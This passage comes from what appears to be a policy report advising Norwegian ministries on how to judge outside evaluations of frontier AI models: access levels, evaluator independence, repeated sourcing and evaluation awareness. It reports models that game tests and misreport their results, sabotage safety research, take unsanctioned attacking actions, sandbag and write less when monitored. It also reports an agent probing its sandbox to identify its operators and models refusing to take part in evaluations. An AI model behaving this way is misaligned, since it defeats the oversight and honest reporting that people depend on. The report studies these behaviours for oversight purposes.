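| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Some published lessons, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI and the evaluators share control over what to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the training run and the access agreed with OpenAI. This lets an evaluator look for faults the company missed, but only in the agreed run.

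Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement. For a government that can't test the model itself, the list of refusals and redactions may be the most useful part of the final report.

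Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

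Dismissing the pilot for this reason would be unfair, because six people who spend four months inside OpenAI will probably learn more than any foreign ministry could from outside. But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title, and asks how to ensure that the results of access are useful. Evaluators working inside Anthropic give Norway no evidence until they publish what they tested, what they found and what they couldn't examine. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

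Funding is another weakness of independent evaluation. Philanthropy has paid for part of it so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this money unpredictable and too small. The article proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it is assessing but still dependent on the industry as a whole, so someone outside the industry should decide who gets the money.

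### Standards for access and independence

A ministry can judge how serious an evaluation was by checking it against AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for access, resources, independence of analysis and openness about methods. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators should at least be able to send the model any questions they like, and ideally they should see its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do the work properly. The evaluators, rather than the developer, should control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

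A reader can apply AEF-1 to any outside test that a system card mentions. If the card says only that an expert firm "reviewed" the model, the ministry can ask how many days the firm had, whether it chose the tests, and whether the developer could change the text. A firm that fell short on any of these points may still have found something important, but its failure to find problems is weaker evidence that none exist.

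AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access", and the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues criticize both documents for not explaining which kind of access an evaluator needs in a given situation. In January 2026 they proposed three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs only, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
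| AL2 | Some view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each word, and substantial information | A large increase in ability |
| AL3 | A full view of the internals, the ability to retrain the model freely, and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Evaluators at the first level (AL1) can still receive the model before its release, sometimes with its refusals and filters removed. The Norwegian ministry can only buy the finished product, so it falls below that level.

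Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they could leak a way around the safeguards or work out protected details of the model's design. Those who work for several developers might also carry secrets from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Evaluators may also have too little time. The EU's Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators never tested.

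Some American states are starting to turn such standards into law. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state formally recognise verification organisations but doesn't require developers to hire one. Illinois goes further and will, from 2028, require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments audited every year by auditors who are financially independent of them. How useful these audits are to Norway will depend on how much of them becomes public.

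Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these laws focus on catastrophic risks and on the model, not on the products that organisations such as hospitals use. They argue that an evaluator's findings should apply only to the version and conditions tested, and should not automatically extend to another country or group of users. They would also let an evaluator conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Without that option, a company could withhold a document and still receive a favourable verdict.

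### Whether developers act on the findings

A developer may leave a problem unfixed even after an evaluator publishes it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and evaluation organisations. The researchers classified 211 of them as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

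Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as unanswered, because the researchers counted only responses that a company had described in public and explicitly linked to the finding. A developer that quietly retrains its model, or tells only the evaluator about the fix, would count as unresponsive. This strict definition is still the right one for a foreign government, which gets no reassurance from a fix it doesn't know about. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the proposal on access levels, so he is not neutral in the debate over evaluation.

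The study found that governments did little better, with documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case. When a UK AISI report describes a weakness in a model, a ministry should therefore ask the supplier what it changed, then rerun a small test to see whether the weakness remains.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

Researchers have proposed ways to verify some claims without trusting either the developer or an evaluator. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The developer would then run a test and produce a proof that a model with this fingerprint gave these answers. A Norwegian official could check the proof on an ordinary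 computer without seeing the weights.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside, and it signs a record of which program ran. A developer could put its model there, and a ministry could add its private test questions. The ministry would get the scores without seeing the weights, and the developer would not see the questions, though everyone would still have to trust the maker of the chip.

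Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for example, still need all the parties to be online at the same time. A proof also covers only the computation, so it could establish that a model failed a hacking test even if the test was too easy or the token budget too small. And unless the developer also proves which model it serves to customers, a customer such as a hospital can't be sure it is using the one that was tested.

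Ministries and developers can already use fingerprints for simpler jobs. Before a trial, the health ministry could give the supplier a fingerprint of its test questions while keeping the questions secret. When the ministry reveals the questions afterwards, the supplier can confirm that it didn't swap in harder ones after seeing the results. A developer could likewise publish a fingerprint of its full test records on release day and show the records to an auditor months later. The auditor would then know that nobody had edited the records since release, though the developer could have left something out from the start.

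## Do the sources confirm one another, or repeat one another?

A ministry that can't run its own checks will often look for a second document that agrees with the first. This helps only if the second document uses different evidence. A system card, a research centre's analysis and a government advisory may all report the same finding because all three rely on the same test.

### How one finding travels

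UK AISI tested Mythos 5 for sabotage of safety research under its agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic published the results in its system card. CAISS in Oslo analysed the card, and Simula then published an article on that analysis. The article repeated, without context, the finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. Simula did attribute the testing to UK AISI and the result to the card. A Norwegian official could now quote the card, the CAISS report and the article, but only one organisation had run the test.

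Other findings reach governments through a second report. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 as part of its evidence on long cyberattacks. Australia's industry department offers that report to policymakers as scientific evidence. An Australian official who quotes the report on cyberattacks may be relying partly on Anthropic without knowing it.

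Sometimes an outside evaluation that appears to confirm a developer's claims relies partly on what the developer told the evaluator. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this partly on its own test and partly on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary before printing it in the card, and METR put the same text on its website. A reader of the card could mistake the summary for fully independent confirmation. METR discloses all of this and refers readers to a later assessment that draws on much more internal information. In that assessment the model is called "Model 3 Early", so a reader could easily think METR had tested two different models.

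Two organisations that seem to agree may be relying on the same test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor, and UK AISI found a similar trend across recent models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. But OpenAI's card includes a British evaluation of this property, which appears in the reference list of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). An official would have to check who ran which test before counting these as two separate confirmations. Google DeepMind's admission that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models adds more, because it concerns a different model and the company has nothing to gain from exaggerating this weakness.

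Collections of evidence make this checking easier. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Ho for the research group Epoch AI, compiles the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. An official who uses such a list should note beside each entry who ran the model, and count each test only once.

### What a second report is worth

A calculation shows how much repetition can mislead. The figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the model is safe, a test leads to a reassuring report 95% of the time. If it is dangerous, the test misses the danger and leads to a reassuring report 30% of the time. After one reassuring report, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

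0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4%

The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| What the ministry has | Dangerous models still cleared | Safe models still cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One reassuring report | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Two independent reassuring reports | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
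| One report and another that repeats it | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Two tests that share most of their errors | 24 | 812 | 2.9% |

For the tests with shared errors, the calculation assumes that the second test misses 80% of the dangerous models the first missed. The ministry then learns little more from two real tests than it would from one.

The mistake grows with the number of documents that repeat a result. A ministry that read one test result in four documents and counted it as four independent reports would estimate the risk at about 0.1%, roughly thirty times too low.

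A second independent test is also valuable because it can contradict the first, which a document that only repeats the first report cannot do. Of the 30 dangerous models that the first test cleared, an independent second test would flag 21, along with 43 of the safe models that the first test cleared. If a ministry has one reassuring and one alarming report on a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore about 33%.

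### Errors that independent testers share

Two institutes can run separate tests and make the same mistake, for example by using the same contaminated benchmark or the same small token budget.

Testers also share software. AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for running tests, along with dozens of ready-made evaluations. This makes it much easier for a small country to start testing, but a fault in one of those evaluations could affect everyone who uses it.

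Some of the sources also share authors. Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk of UK AISI co-wrote three of the works discussed below: a benchmark for evaluation awareness, a study of sabotage, and an investigation of the institute's July incident. This overlap is unsurprising in a field with few specialists, but it means the three works are not entirely independent.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is probably the most serious of the shared errors, because it can affect every tester at once. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can do this, using 413 records of AI systems being tested and 333 of AI systems in real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether each record came from a test, and the share of answers pointing to a test became the record's score. Test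 records scored higher than real ones in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

Small differences between models in this study mean little, because a set of questions that worked well for one model could be almost useless for another, and records produced by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that read them. The study also measured only what models can recognise when asked, so it doesn't show how often they think about it unprompted.

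An agent may find more direct clues. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean that the model was certain, or that it behaved differently as a result. Two days later, *KI-Modelle* (2026), a blog post by the German consultancy ctsd, misreported this as the model correctly suspecting a test 96% of the time and therefore behaving differently in real use. The post also wrongly attributed a mathematics result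 for GPT-6 Astra to "GPT-o3".

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has a lower figure, 43%, which measures something else. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it is the share of audit transcripts in which Anthropic's investigators, using tools that read the model's internal activity, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For Opus 5 it was 32%. The card gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so cheema argues that readers can't tell how far to discount Anthropic's other results.

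### Why claims about behaviour suffer more than claims about ability

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it is being watched. Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave badly because it treats nothing in a simulation as real. One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line was added stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

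If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, a second institute will find the same good behaviour as the first. A health ministry should therefore treat several reports that an agent never deceived its testers as only slightly stronger evidence than one.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during UK AISI's July exercise, they reran the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for believing so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

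Claims about maximum ability are affected differently, because a model that really does take over a simulated company network has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. The two main errors are that the model may look less able because it deliberately does badly, or more able because it cheats, as UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes. Testers can look for cheating by reading what the model did, but deliberate failure leaves less evidence. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires testing methods that minimise this risk, as well as safety margins in decisions about how much risk is acceptable.

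A Norwegian energy regulator worried about criminals can rely fairly well on a test in which a model hacks successfully, because a criminal would tell the model to attack. For a hospital that wants to let an agent work unsupervised, the agent's abilities matter less than how it behaves when unwatched, and a test showing that it can do something is little evidence of when it will try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces this distinction between ability and behavior to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues.

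### What testers do about it

No countermeasure has solved the problem so far. One approach is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and in real use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the Beam model found similar rates, except in its jailbreak test. Its researchers warn that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

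Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity so that it treats a test more like real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this has made some models behave more as they do outside tests. But the studies reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that the effect differs between models in size and direction. Adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, so a tester who deletes those remarks has probably not removed the problem.

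AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by watching its models during training and internal use, and by having other AI agents search for misbehaviour. The article relies on a single report by The Decoder. Watching real work avoids an artificial test, but it often depends on reading the model's written reasoning. ifeng reports that recent models are better than older models at leaving out specified content when told to, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less once they knew a monitor was watching. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that needs long reasoning.

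An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, citing an Anthropic document, reports that one evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A ministry should treat such a refusal as a missing report, neither reassuring nor alarming.

### When sources disagree

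Disagreement is often more informative than agreement, because the ministry can ask what the two sides did differently. DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how far V4 Pro was behind American models, mainly because they chose different benchmarks.

UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated the July incident and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A bank needs to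 know which it is, because better training should also make the model safer in the bank's own systems, while awareness of a test might make no difference there.

The institute's results have also changed with its methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, but two of them often refused to take part, so some runs could not show what they would have done. AISI later gave models work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 did not appear to have the same problem. The institute warned that it had tested few scenarios and that the models might have recognised them as tests. A reader of only the first study could have concluded that sabotage was not a concern.

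In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a set of tasks designed to tempt it, and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In some cases, Fable's code used different numbers from the ones it reported. The graders had caught this, but their accusations looked like mistakes at first because Fable's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws it could exploit. Overall, it seemed to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5, so a buyer who had seen only the first set of scores would have thought it about three times as honest.
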